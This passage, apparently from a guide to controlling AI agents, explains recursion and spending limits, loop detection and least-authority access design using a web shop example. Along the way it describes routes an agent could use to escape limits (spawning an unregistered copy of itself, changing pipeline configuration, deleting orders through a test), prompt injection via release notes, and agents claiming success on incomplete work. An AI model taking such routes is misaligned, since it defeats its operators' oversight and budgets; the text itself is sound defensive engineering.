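Raising the depth from 2 to 5 multiplies the possible bill by 28, even though each agent's limits stay the same. Of the 364 agents, 243 are at the deepest level, so lowering the depth by one removes two thirds of them. Raising the fan-out from 3 to 5 at depth 2 has a much smaller effect, giving 31 agents and a possible bill of $366.

In the web shop, the $20 cap would stop the run long before it cost $153, because the sub-agents' spending counts towards the first agent's run. If 13 agents shared the $20 equally, each could take 15 steps. The total of 195 is higher than the 66 steps one agent could take alone, because every sub-agent starts with a short history.

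The formula holds only if the fan-out limit counts every sub-agent an agent ever starts. Some systems limit only how many run at once. Suppose an agent starts one sub-agent in each of its 50 steps and waits for it to finish, and each sub-agent does the same. With a maximum depth of 2, at most three agents are running at once, but the run includes 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 agents in total. At $11.80 each, they would cost about $30,000.

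A direct limit on the total prevents this. The program that launches agents keeps one count of every agent started in the run and refuses to start the fourteenth. The count must include agents that have finished or failed, since a parent could otherwise keep replacing failed sub-agents without reaching the limit. As with a shared budget, the launcher must check and increase the count in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents could both read a count of 12 and each start a sub-agent, bringing the total to 14.

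### How a depth counter travels

Depth needs no shared counter, because each agent's depth depends only on its parent's. The launcher can enforce the limit as follows:

1. It records a depth of 0 for the first agent.
2. When an agent asks for a sub-agent, the launcher looks up that agent's depth in its own records.
3. If the depth is already 2, the launcher refuses, and the agent has to do the work itself.
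4. Otherwise, it starts the sub-agent and records its depth as one more than its parent's.

The launcher has to track the recursion depth. If the model supplied the depth as an argument, it could omit or miscopy the number, and an instruction injected into a release note could make it write 0. When launchers on several machines need the depth, they can put it in the sub-agent's signed credential, where the agent can't change it.

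Internet packets carry a similar counter, called the time to live in IPv4 and the hop limit in IPv6. The sender sets it to at most 255, and every router that forwards the packet subtracts one. If the counter reaches zero, the router discards the packet and normally notifies the sender. Without this counter, a packet could circle forever between two routers that each list the other as the next step toward its destination. The scheme works because the routers do the subtracting, so it doesn't depend on the sender's cooperation.

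A relay that copies a packet's contents into a new packet restarts the count. An agent with command-line access may be able to get around the depth limit in much the same way, by starting another copy of the agent program with an ordinary command. The launcher has no record of the new copy, so the copy has no assigned depth. The operator can remove the agent program from the sandbox, or have the gateway refuse model calls from any agent that the launcher hasn't registered.

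Some ordinary business software now has depth limits too. *Infinite recursion protection* describes one for workflows on Bubble, a service for building web applications without writing code. New applications have had a default limit of 10 since July 2024, but owners of older ones have to switch it on. Bubble advises customers who use recursion on purpose to set the limit high enough for their longest intended chain. A depth limit doesn't restrict how many workflows a single workflow can start. If one starts 1,000 others, each of them has a depth of 1 and passes the check.

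### What the frameworks count

LangGraph's "recursion limit" caps the number of rounds an agent can run, called super-steps, rather than the depth of recursion. A developer builds the agent as a graph of functions called nodes, for example one that calls the model and one that runs tools, and the framework executes the graph in super-steps. According to LangGraph's documentation, the JavaScript version stops with an error after 25 super-steps by default.

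If the model and the tools have separate nodes, each turn of the loop takes two super-steps. The default limit of 25 then allows only about 12 turns, and the dependency agent would need a limit of about 100 to take its 50 steps. Developers find this confusing, and some have asked on LangChain's forum what the number refers to.

LangGraph's recursion limit counts super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel count as a single super-step. In LangChain's *How to control graph recursion limit*, a graph with four nodes takes three super-steps because two of the nodes run in parallel. LangGraph can also start one worker for each item in a list whose length the developer doesn't know in advance. A list of 1,000 packages could therefore start 1,000 workers but add only one super-step to the count. Because the limit doesn't restrict how many workers run in parallel, developers have to limit that number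 separately.

According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* page, the error usually means that the graph contains a cycle with no exit, although complex graphs can reach the default limit in normal operation. The page shows developers how to raise the limit, using 1,000 as the example. For the dependency agent, 1,000 super-steps would be 500 turns, which would cost $1,018 without a spending cap if the model accepted prompts of up to a million tokens.

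A limit that an operator sets may also fail to take effect. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a post on LangChain's forum, the user rkauf reports that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the deployed version still stopped at 25. That failure only interrupted work, but a limit can also end up higher than the operator intended. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a library that rejects any value below 25 and uses the next available setting or the default, so an operator who enters 10 would get a higher limit. It is therefore worth testing the limit where the agent will run, with a scripted model that never finishes.

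Other tools limit different things. By default in 2025, the OpenAI Agents SDK stopped a run with an error after ten turns, and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) allowed 500 model calls. Claude Code had an optional limit on turns for unattended runs, and its sub-agents couldn't start other sub-agents, which amounts to a maximum depth of 1. Codex had the same default depth in early 2026, with a separate limit on how many agents could be open at once. These defaults can change with any update, so an operator should set them explicitly.

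Ye and Tan compare eight frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's ADK. All eight let developers set a maximum number of iterations and a timeout. Seven fully support limits on model tokens, and LangGraph partially supports them. Ye and Tan found no framework with a built-in cost budget or with rules that keep sub-agents' budgets within the parent's. The comparison also includes a row for Ye and Tan's own invention, which none of the eight frameworks offers. It doesn't cover delegation depth, fan-out or the total number of agents.

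### Testing a lower limit

Ye and Tan also tested how tighter limits affect a pair of agents. One agent wrote Python code for a programming problem, and the other ran tests and either approved the code or sent it back. The pair attempted each of 70 problems twice. In one version, they had at most three rounds and 50,000 model tokens, and their prompts showed how much was left. In the other, they had six rounds and no token limit, and they weren't told how much they had used.

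With the stricter limits, average token use fell 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. Token use also varied far less between problems. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems instead of 42. This difference was not statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real loss of quality.

The round limit alone probably doesn't explain the saving. Model calls fell only by half, from 9 to 4.5 per problem, so the average call must have shrunk by about 80%. Stopping early avoids the later calls, which include the longest histories, but the agents may also have written less because their prompts showed the budget. The experiment changed the round limit, the token limit and the prompts together, so it can't separate their effects.

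In a smaller experiment with 24 crisis communication exercises, one agent without the additional limits got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything. With the limits, it completed the same exercise. This shows that a limit can sometimes improve the result as well as reduce spending, though one case doesn't show how often that happens.

### Loops that pass through several services

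All these counters cover a single run, so they don't stop a loop that continues through new runs. Suppose the dependency agent opens a pull request, which automatically starts a code review agent. The reviewer's comment then automatically starts the dependency agent again. Each time, the dependency agent begins at depth 0 with a new allowance of 50 steps and $20. Neither agent starts the other directly, so the launcher's records show only a series of short, normal runs.

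AWS Lambda is a service that runs a customer's code whenever a chosen event occurs. If the code reads a message from a queue and writes its result to the same queue, the result triggers the code again. In 2023, AWS introduced detection for such loops. Its software attached a tracing record to each event, and Lambda used it to count how many times the same original event had led back to the same function. After about 16 times, Lambda stopped the function and notified the customer.

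This works only if every service in the loop passes on the record. At first, Lambda detected loops through AWS's queue and notification services. If a loop went through a database that dropped the record, each pass looked like a new event.

The web shop has the same difficulty, because its code host might not pass on an identifier from the agent's run. The pipeline that starts the agents can keep a count for each pull request and start the dependency agent at most three times. The agent shouldn't write this count into the pull request, since the model could alter it. Ignoring comments from other agents would be simpler, but it would also prevent useful exchanges with the reviewer. If both measures fail, the daily cap of $60 per service identity stops the dependency agent after three runs at $20 each.

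### Detecting repetition and lack of progress

The surrounding program can sometimes recognise a loop long before the agent reaches its step limit. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, recommends computing a short fingerprint of every tool call from the tool's name and inputs. The program stores the fingerprints and stops the agent when one repeats within a conversation. For tools that agents often call repeatedly, such as a status check, Anhaia would wait for the third occurrence.

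Even then, the dependency agent would trigger false alarms, because it needs to run the same test command with the same inputs after every edit. A detector that stopped it at the second or third test run would prevent most useful work. The program could include the result in the fingerprint, so that a test run counts as repeated only if the outcome is also the same. This is better for tests, but an agent waiting for a slow job may get the reply "still running" ten times when nothing is wrong.

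Anhaia suggests giving legitimate retries a separate tool name so that they don't match the original call. This reduces false alarms, but the model chooses which tool to use, so a stuck agent gets extra attempts by switching between the names.

Exact fingerprints also miss many loops. Two agents that keep asking each other for clarification may word their questions slightly differently each time, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. Comparing the meaning of messages would catch more of these loops, but it would also mistake more legitimate questions for repetitions.

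Measuring progress avoids the need to compare calls. For the dependency agent, a program outside the model could count the packages that are up to date and pass their tests, and stop the run if the count hasn't risen for 15 steps. A stuck agent would then stop well before step 50. But if the payment library renames a function, the agent may need 20 edits before any test passes again, and the check would end the run during the hardest part of the job.

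Even a fairly accurate loop detector can produce mostly false alarms, because most runs don't loop. Suppose 5 runs in 1,000 get stuck, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will catch four or five loops and flag about 20 normal runs, so roughly four alarms in five are false. It is better suited to pausing an agent or sending a warning than to ending the run, since the step limit will still end any run that keeps looping.

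Many companies appear to have no automatic loop detection. Cognizant (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 250 senior managers responsible for technology spending at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Only 32% said their organisation had safeguards that stop an agent stuck in a loop or repeating failed attempts, the least common type of safeguard in the survey. Almost all (97%) reported at least one agent session that exceeded its expected cost or activity, though that could include very minor overruns, and 36% reported a material effect on budgets or operations. Cognizant sells software for controlling AI costs, and its figures come from managers' reports rather than measurements of their systems.

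### The $47,000 loop

In the best-known story about a runaway agent system, two agents talked to each other for eleven days, at a reported cost of $47,000. Ye and Tan open their paper with the story and cite a November 2025 article on the news site Tech Startups. According to Anhaia, it first appeared in a blog post on Medium.

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the account by GetOnStack, the company that reported the loss. GetOnStack had built a four-agent system for market research. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange. The system had no iteration limit or cost alerts.

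The published figures don't add up. GetOnStack gives weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658 and leave $21,342 unexplained. If the team stopped the loop during the fourth week, as the account suggests, eleven days would reach back only into the third week, and those two weeks together cost $24,640.

The company also had a reason to publicise the loss, because it was developing a product to prevent such failures. ZenML points out that the account also serves as a pitch for it. The later versions repeat the original figures without adding evidence. Some add details, such as the four agents' roles, which Anhaia found in the Tech Startups article but not in the Medium post. The amount therefore can't be confirmed. It would be more than twenty times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue, about $2,150.

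The mechanism is much easier to believe than the amount, since loops between agents occur elsewhere. Such a loop is also a useful test of the four limits. If each request for clarification started a new sub-agent, a depth limit of 2 would end the exchange almost at once. But if two existing agents were sending messages back and forth, neither the depth nor the number of agents would increase. A step limit would help only if it covered the whole conversation. If each agent got a fresh 50 steps whenever a message arrived, the exchange could go on indefinitely without reaching any of the four limits. To prevent this, the program that delivers the messages would have to count them too.

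### What happens at the limit

The simplest response is to stop with an error. This makes the failure obvious, but it can waste the work already done. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, the developer nirgi reports that LangGraph's error leaves the caller without the agent's partial response. For the dependency agent, that could mean paying $11.80 and losing several completed updates. Saving the state after every step prevents that loss.

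The program can instead warn the agent while it still has steps left, just as it warns the agent when spending reaches $18 of its $20 cap. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a graph can check how many steps remain and return its results before the error occurs. The dependency agent could use its last five steps to tidy up and list the packages it hasn't reached.

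Partial results need to be labelled as incomplete, particularly when they come from a sub-agent. If a sub-agent has checked six of ten packages and returns "no problems found", the parent may report that all ten are safe. ZenML lists agents claiming success without completing the task as a common failure of such systems. The surrounding program should therefore attach the label, because it has the step count and doesn't rely on the model to report that the work is incomplete.

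The program can also pause the run and ask a person whether to continue. LangGraph supports this by saving the state and resuming when the person answers. A paused agent makes no model calls, so waiting until morning costs almost nothing. But someone has to be responsible for answering, and only 46% of the organisations in Cognizant's survey had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person should step in.

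Whoever approves more steps should also see how much those steps would cost. If the dependency agent stops after 50 steps, its $20 cap leaves room for 16 more. Those 16 steps would cost $8.00, slightly more than the first 40 steps did.

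## The principle of least authority

The limits on rate, spending and recursion would not stop the dependency agent from deleting the shop's order database in its first step, for about four cents. Only its lack of access to the database prevents this. The usual rule for deciding how much access a program should have dates from the 1970s.

### Least privilege in 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a paper about computers shared by many people, uses an airline's booking system as an example. Reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, and boarding agents can also print the passenger lists for their own flights. The airline might withhold those lists from reservation agents so that a police request for one goes to a suitable manager.

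Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can affect one another, which makes unintended uses of privileges less likely. If someone suspects misuse, they have fewer programs to examine. For example, if orders disappear from a web shop where only two of the five agents can change the order database, staff only need to check those two.

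Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access unless a rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this default because people are more likely to notice mistakes. If the operator forgets to grant the dependency agent access to the package registry, the run fails and somebody notices. But if the operator lists what the agent may not touch and forgets the order database, everything keeps working, and the gap may remain until an attacker finds it.

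Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the access rules may have changed since. The dependency agent's one-hour certificate carries this risk.

### Permission and authority

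Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, says it is unclear what "privilege" meant in the 1975 paper. He distinguishes permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which covers every effect a program can cause, including through other programs. In his example, Alice may write to a computer's password file and Bob may not, but Bob can send Alice messages, and she writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has authority, but not permission, to change the file.

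The dependency agent could be in Bob's position. Suppose it has permission to edit one branch of the shop's code and to ask the build pipeline to test that branch. The pipeline has a credential that lets it change the order database, because some tests load sample orders. If the agent adds a test that deletes all orders, the pipeline will run the test and delete them. The agent has never connected to the database, and the database wouldn't appear in a list of the agent's permissions.

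An operator who minimised only permissions could remove nothing here, because the agent needs both permissions for its task. The operator has to change the helper instead, for example by giving the pipeline a credential for a test database that contains only sample orders. This is why Miller prefers the term "least authority".

Authority is harder to determine than permission, because it depends on what all the programs involved will do. Miller therefore uses upper bounds:

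actual authority ⊆ bound from permissions and behaviour ⊆ bound from permissions alone

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The operator can find the bound from permissions alone by drawing an arrow from each program to everything it may access, then following the arrows from the agent. If no path leads to the order database, the agent can't affect it by ordinary means. If a path exists, the agent might be able to affect it.

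Knowing how a helper program behaves can sometimes let an operator rule out an action that the permissions alone suggest is possible. Suppose an agent can query a sales program whose credential allows changes to the order database, but which only ever returns yesterday's total. The agent is connected to the database through the program, but anyone who reads the program's code can see that the agent can't use it to delete an order. This conclusion holds only while the code is correct and nobody changes it. The operator can't reach the same conclusion when the helper is another agent, because there is no fixed program to read. If the dependency agent can send messages to the support agent, the operator should assume that it may be able to use all of the support agent's permissions.

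Miller defined these terms informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A helper can also misuse its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

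1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. Staff changed the compiler to record which language features people used, in a statistics file in SYSX. So that it could write this file, they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
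4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence and allowed it.
5. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information, which was lost.

The compiler had authority from two sources. It needed the user's permissions to write the user's output, and its own licence to write the statistics. When it opened a file, it could not specify which authority to use, so the operating system applied the compiler's licence to a file name the user had chosen. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy.

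None of the obvious checks would have worked well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse all writes to SYSX, since some users might have legitimate access there. Blocking only the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until staff added the licence.

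Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. This would have stopped the overwriting, but some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also had kinds of authority unrelated to files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The web shop's support agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it can read every order, and a customer asks for the delivery address of order 1042, which belongs to someone else. If the agent looks up the order with its own credential, the database returns the address and the agent passes it on. The customer hasn't stolen anything or tricked the model with hidden instructions. To prevent this, the surrounding program can make the lookup with a credential that can read only the orders of the customer who is asking.

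### References that carry permission

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which applies to whatever a program does, without the program having to select it. A program usually gets this authority from the account it runs under. How much authority a program needs depends partly on how its caller tells it what to work on.

Miller illustrates the principle with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, cp receives two names and opens the files itself. Since the user might name any file, cp needs access to all the user's files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell, which interprets the user's commands, opens the files and gives cat one connection for reading and another for writing. So cat needs access only to those two files. Ordinary Unix gives both programs all of the user's authority anyway.

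A capability is a reference that identifies an object and gives permission to use it, like the open connections that cat receives. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as "an unforgeable ticket". With capabilities, the compiler would have held one for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied another for the debugging output. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file couldn't have supplied a capability for it, so the compiler wouldn't have needed to check file names.

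The operating system has to stop programs from forging capabilities. In KeyKOS, which Hardy and others developed, capabilities are called keys, and only the kernel, the privileged core of the system, can read a key's bits. Programs refer to their keys by slot number, so a program can't obtain a key by guessing its bits.

In the model that Miller sets out, a program called Bob can obtain a reference to another, Carol, in only four ways:

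- Bob has the reference from the start.
- Bob creates Carol.
- Bob's creator already has the reference and gives it to Bob when creating him.
- Alice, who has references to both Bob and Carol, sends Bob a copy of her reference to Carol.

Two groups of programs with no references connecting them can never become connected. To find out how the dependency agent might reach the order database, an operator needs to examine only the programs that could pass the agent a reference.

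An API key also works for whoever holds it, but it typically gives access to a whole account. The program still has to name the file or record it wants, so it can become a confused deputy, as the compiler did.

An agent that holds several capabilities can also use the wrong one. The compiler's code fixed which file each kind of output should go to, but an agent's model makes that choice during the run. If the dependency agent holds capabilities for both the code and the order database, injected text in a release note may lead it to use the one for the database. The operator therefore still has to keep the number of capabilities small.

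### Processor time and storage as authority

KeyKOS also used keys to limit how much processor time and storage a program could consume. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, reports that the system's developers had to provide more accurate accounting than any existing system offered and let customers who didn't trust one another share the system securely. KeyKOS ran commercial applications from January 1983.

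A KeyKOS program could run only if it had a key to a meter, an object that held an allowance of processor time. In *KeyKOS Architecture*, Hardy (1985) explains that meters formed a hierarchy in which every meter except the top one had a superior. The time a program used counted against its own meter and every meter above it. When any of these meters reached zero, the program stopped and the kernel called another program, that meter's keeper. The keeper could add time and restart the stopped program with its data intact.

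A meter had two kinds of key. An ordinary meter key let its holder use the meter's time and create inferior meters, but refilling the meter required a service key. A program with only an ordinary key could therefore share its allowance with others but not increase it.

An inferior meter could also show more time than its superior had left, as a participant recalls in the mailing-list discussion *Questions about KeyKOS*. Suppose a meter holds ten seconds and has two inferior meters of eight seconds each. If a program on the first uses seven seconds, three remain in the superior meter. A program on the second can then run for only three seconds, even though its own meter still shows five when it stops. The shop's five agents have the same problem, because their $60 caps add up to $300 under a project cap of $200.

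KeyKOS allocated storage through space banks, in pages of 4,096 bytes. A department that had paid for a megabyte received a key to a bank of 256 pages and could set up inferior banks with their own limits. A bank could also reclaim every page it had allocated, and the kernel then disabled all keys to those pages.

The money an agent spends on model calls is like processor time, because it can't be recovered once used. A limit on calls in progress is more like a limit on storage, since each call frees its place when it ends.

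An operator could apply the same idea to model calls by having the gateway issue each run a reference to its own $20 budget and require that reference with every call. The reference would identify the budget to charge and show that the caller may use it, so the gateway wouldn't have to rely on a label supplied by the program. KeyKOS could stop a program as soon as its time ran out, but a gateway can't undo the cost of a call it has already sent, so it still has to reserve the money beforehand.

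### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems instead use access control lists, which record who may use each object. In 1974, the computer scientist Butler Lampson compared the two approaches using a table called an access matrix. For part of the web shop, it might look like this:

| | Shop's code | Order database | Customer mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency agent | Read, write | None | None |
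| Support agent | None | Read | Read, write |
| Build pipeline | Read | Read, write | None |

An access list stores one column of the table with the object, while a program's capabilities correspond to one row. Since both describe the same table, many people concluded that they were equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) disputed this in *Capability Myths Demolished*. According to Agent Communications Vault's summary, the paper also rejects the claims that capability systems can't confine a program and that nobody can revoke a capability.

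The matrix shows who has which permissions at one moment. It doesn't show who may change the entries or how a program indicates which permission it is using, which was the compiler's problem. Miller adds that Lampson himself had pointed out several differences in the protection the two approaches offer, and that later readers overlooked them.

People doubted that capability systems could confine programs because a program that holds a capability can normally pass it on. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) reports that many people therefore thought these systems couldn't enforce rules such as military secrecy levels. KeyKOS let programs copy keys (its capabilities) freely but could build a compartment around a program. Objects inside the compartment held no keys that let them change anything outside it, except keys that had passed an audit, so the program had no way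 to send its keys out. This doesn't rule out hidden signals, such as a program varying how much processor time it uses.

#### Revocation and review

An operator can revoke access by deleting a name from an access list or, with capabilities, by using a method that David Redell described in 1974 and Miller calls a caretaker. The operator gives the dependency agent a reference to a small forwarding program instead of to the code repository. The program passes on requests while a switch is on and refuses them when it is off, and only the operator can change the switch. A gateway between an agent and a service can work the same way.

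The caretaker fails if the object behind it gives out a direct reference to itself, because the agent can then bypass the forwarder. Miller describes a stronger version, the membrane, which also wraps every reference that passes through it in either direction, so that one switch disables all the wrapped references. Neither method can take back information the agent has already read, nor can removing a name from an access list.

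The difficulty of reviewing who has access is a harder objection to answer. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use an object. Miller points out that such a list would omit anyone who reaches the object through a caretaker, since only the caretaker has direct access. The list would also omit the dependency agent's route to the order database through the pipeline, and that route exists even in a system with ordinary access lists.

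An access list is still useful, because an operator who finds the build pipeline on the order database's list knows which program to investigate next. If programs can copy capabilities freely, there may be no record of which programs hold them. A gateway that issues and logs every capability could provide that record, but programs would then have to ask it for each copy instead of passing capabilities directly to one another.

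#### Adoption

Capabilities are still much less common than access lists. Hardy writes that his team had expected capabilities to use up most of the system's storage, but that they replaced so many other mechanisms that the resulting systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists. He worked for Key Logic, which sold KeyKOS, and gives no measurements for the comparison. According to Rajunas and colleagues, the security of KeyKOS depended on 25,000 lines of code in the kernel and another 25,000 outside it working correctly.

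Existing software is a large obstacle to least authority. Hardy warns that some systems added capabilities to their older mechanisms and got the disadvantages of both, and he recommends building the whole system on capabilities. But few companies can replace everything they run. KeyKOS could run Unix on top of its own kernel, which preserved old programs, but those programs were still written to open files by name.

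Java prevents code from making up references, but Miller explains that it falls short of a capability language because any program can use certain system classes that carry authority, even if its caller doesn't want it to. Capabilities are also hard to learn about. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) complained that most explanations of them were very long, very old or tied to a particular language or operating system.

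### Whether a permission can leak

An operator may also want to know whether an agent could ever gain a permission it doesn't have now. Saltzer and Schroeder ask this about a user named O'Hara and a file X. Someone has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make such changes, and so on.

In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible system, whether a permission can leak. Their model consists of an access matrix and a set of commands that change it. A command first checks that certain permissions are present. It can then add or remove permissions, or create or delete users and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else permission to read it. A permission leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell of the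 matrix that didn't contain it before.

The proof uses the matrix as the memory of an imaginary computer. Permissions in the cells represent the stored symbols, and the commands carry out the computer's steps, creating another object whenever it needs more memory. A final command grants the permission in question only when the computation finishes. Deciding whether the permission can leak therefore means deciding whether the computation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide that for all programs.

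The theorem shows only that some sets of commands make it undecidable whether a permission will leak, but Miller notes that people often take it to mean that nobody can ever determine this. Researchers have proved that the question is decidable in at least three protection systems. One is the take-grant model, in which permissions spread between programs according to a few fixed rules. Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1976 that a computer can answer the question for this model in time proportional to the size of the system.

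The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, because the matrix then has a fixed size and a computer could in principle search every possible version of it. Suppose the shop has six identities, 20 resources and three kinds of permission. The matrix then has 360 entries, each either present or absent, so there are 2³⁶⁰ possible matrices, or about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸, which is too many to search in practice.

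If the commands also only add permissions, the check is easy. The operator's program applies every command it can until nothing changes, which takes at most 360 additions, and then checks the result for leaks. Real systems also remove permissions, but the program can ignore removals without missing a leak, because no command requires a permission to be absent. At worst, it reports a leak that couldn't happen. Preventing agents from creating identities therefore makes their future permissions easier to check, and it also protects their spending caps.

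The check still covers only permissions. It could correctly show that the dependency agent will never gain permission to change the order database, even if the agent could delete every order by adding a test for the pipeline to run.

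## Roles for agents

The web shop's operator could fill in the access matrix cell by cell, granting each agent its permissions directly. Most organisations instead group permissions into roles and assign the roles to people and programs. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) sets out the standard account of this approach. According to NIST, a model combining this framework with an earlier one became an American standard in 2004.

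### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

A permission combines an operation with an object, such as reading the code repository. The model connects users to permissions through two lists, one of the roles each user holds and one of the permissions each role contains. A user can hold several roles, and several roles can contain the same permission. An agent's service identity counts as a user in the model.

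Sandhu and colleagues distinguish a role from a group, which is typically just a set of users. A role's permissions are all in one place, but an administrator might have to search the access list of every object to find out what a group's members may do.

If five agents need the same eight permissions, granting them directly takes 40 entries. A role takes 13, with eight to give the role its permissions and five to assign it to the agents. A sixth agent then needs one more entry instead of eight. A role with a single member takes nine entries instead of eight, but it may still be worth having because people can review it as a unit and assign it to the agent's successor.

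Users work in sessions, and each session activates some or all of the roles its user holds. A session has only the permissions of its active roles. A developer who also administers the shop's accounts can therefore leave her administrator role inactive while she writes code. For an agent, the launcher should choose the roles, because if the model could activate them, an instruction hidden in a release note could cause it to do so.

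Sandhu calls this base model RBAC0 and adds two extensions. In RBAC1, roles form a hierarchy in which one role inherits another's permissions. For example, a "dependency updater" role could inherit from "code reader". Inheritance saves work but can spread a mistake. If someone adds access to the order database to "code reader" because a debugging agent needs it, the dependency updater gets that access too.

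RBAC2 adds constraints, and RBAC3 combines both extensions. The best-known constraint is separation of duty, which keeps one user from completing a sensitive operation alone. The 2004 standard defines two forms of it. Under the static form, no user may hold two conflicting roles, such as "change author" and "change approver". Under the dynamic form, a user may hold both but can't activate them in the same session. The dynamic form still lets a developer write a change in one session and approve it in another, so the code host also needs a rule against approving one's own changes.

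Separation of duty is weaker between agents than between people. If the dependency agent writes a change and a review agent approves it, two identities have taken part, but both agents may have read the same malicious release note and may run on the same model.

### A role for the dependency agent

Microsoft recommends designing roles around the smallest meaningful units of work rather than teams. For the dependency agent, the operator can decide on each operation in the task.

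| Operation | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's code | Yes | The agent has to find where the shop uses each package |
| Read the package registry and release notes | Yes | They show what has changed |
| Write to its own branch | Yes | The updates go there |
| Open a pull request | Yes | This asks a developer to review the updates |
| Merge a pull request | No | A developer decides what reaches customers |
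| Deploy the shop | No | The pipeline does this after a merge |
| Read production data | No | The tests use sample orders |
| Change limits, roles or identities | No | The agent could otherwise remove its own restrictions |

Microsoft also advises using separate roles for reading and writing when a workflow includes both. The first two permissions could form a "dependency reader" role and the next two a "dependency writer" role. A run that only lists outdated packages would then need no write access.

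Some of these limits are harder to enforce than they look. Many code hosts grant write access to a whole repository, so the operator may need a separate rule to protect the main branch. If the code host automatically merges every pull request that passes its tests, an agent that can open pull requests can in effect merge its own code. The operator can require a person to approve merges. The agent could also deploy its code by changing the pipeline's configuration, so the operator can require approval for those changes too, as with changes to the files that define the shop's cloud accounts.

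### Ceilings and denials

Agents' roles tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than necessary instead of redesigning the role. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against a similar habit of adding permissions in response to access errors without checking whether the agent should have made the request.

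A permission boundary limits the effect of such additions. It lists the most that an identity may ever do and grants nothing itself. An organisation can set another ceiling for all its accounts, and a temporary credential can carry a third for one session. An identity's effective permissions are roughly:

(role ∩ boundary ∩ organisation's ceiling ∩ session's ceiling) − explicit denials

The symbol ∩ means that the agent has only the permissions that appear in every set. Suppose the operator gives every coding agent a boundary that covers the code, the package registry and pull requests. If a colleague later adds the order database to the dependency agent's role, the agent still can't access the database. The boundary is useful only if the people and programs that can edit the role can't also edit the boundary.

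An explicit denial overrides any grant, which makes it convenient for exceptions, such as letting the agent write to everything on its branch except the pipeline's configuration. But a list of denials omits whatever the operator forgot, so it can't replace a boundary.

### Comparing granted and used permissions

The operator can also look for permissions that an agent has but never uses. AWS offers a tool that reads the log of an identity's past calls and proposes a policy that covers only those calls. AWS recommends a review every quarter. If the dependency agent's role has 12 permissions and the agent used only 7 of them in three months of logs, the operator can check whether it needs the other 5.

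Some of those five may still be necessary. A permission that the agent needs once a year will be missing from three of the four quarterly logs. If the operator removes it, the run that needs it will fail, but the operator can restore it then.

The opposite mistake, granting a permission the task doesn't need, is harder to notice. An agent may read unnecessary files to be thorough, or because it followed injected instructions, and the log records these reads like any others. A policy generated from the log would then continue to allow them. The operator should therefore also check whether the task requires each of the seven used permissions.

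Refused calls are also worth reading. If an agent suddenly tries to access customer mail, its task may have changed or someone may have manipulated it. Microsoft recommends fresh approval whenever a workflow changes materially, which catches a changed task earlier than a quarterly review would.

### The right to raise a cap

Somebody also has permission to change the dependency agent's $60 cap. OX Security's *Two Clicks to $1M* describes how this kind of permission went wrong in 2025 in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. A new developer at OX spent the team's monthly Cursor budget within hours. He then found in his settings that he could raise the team's limit to more than $1 million, although he wasn't an administrator. No administrator received a notification.

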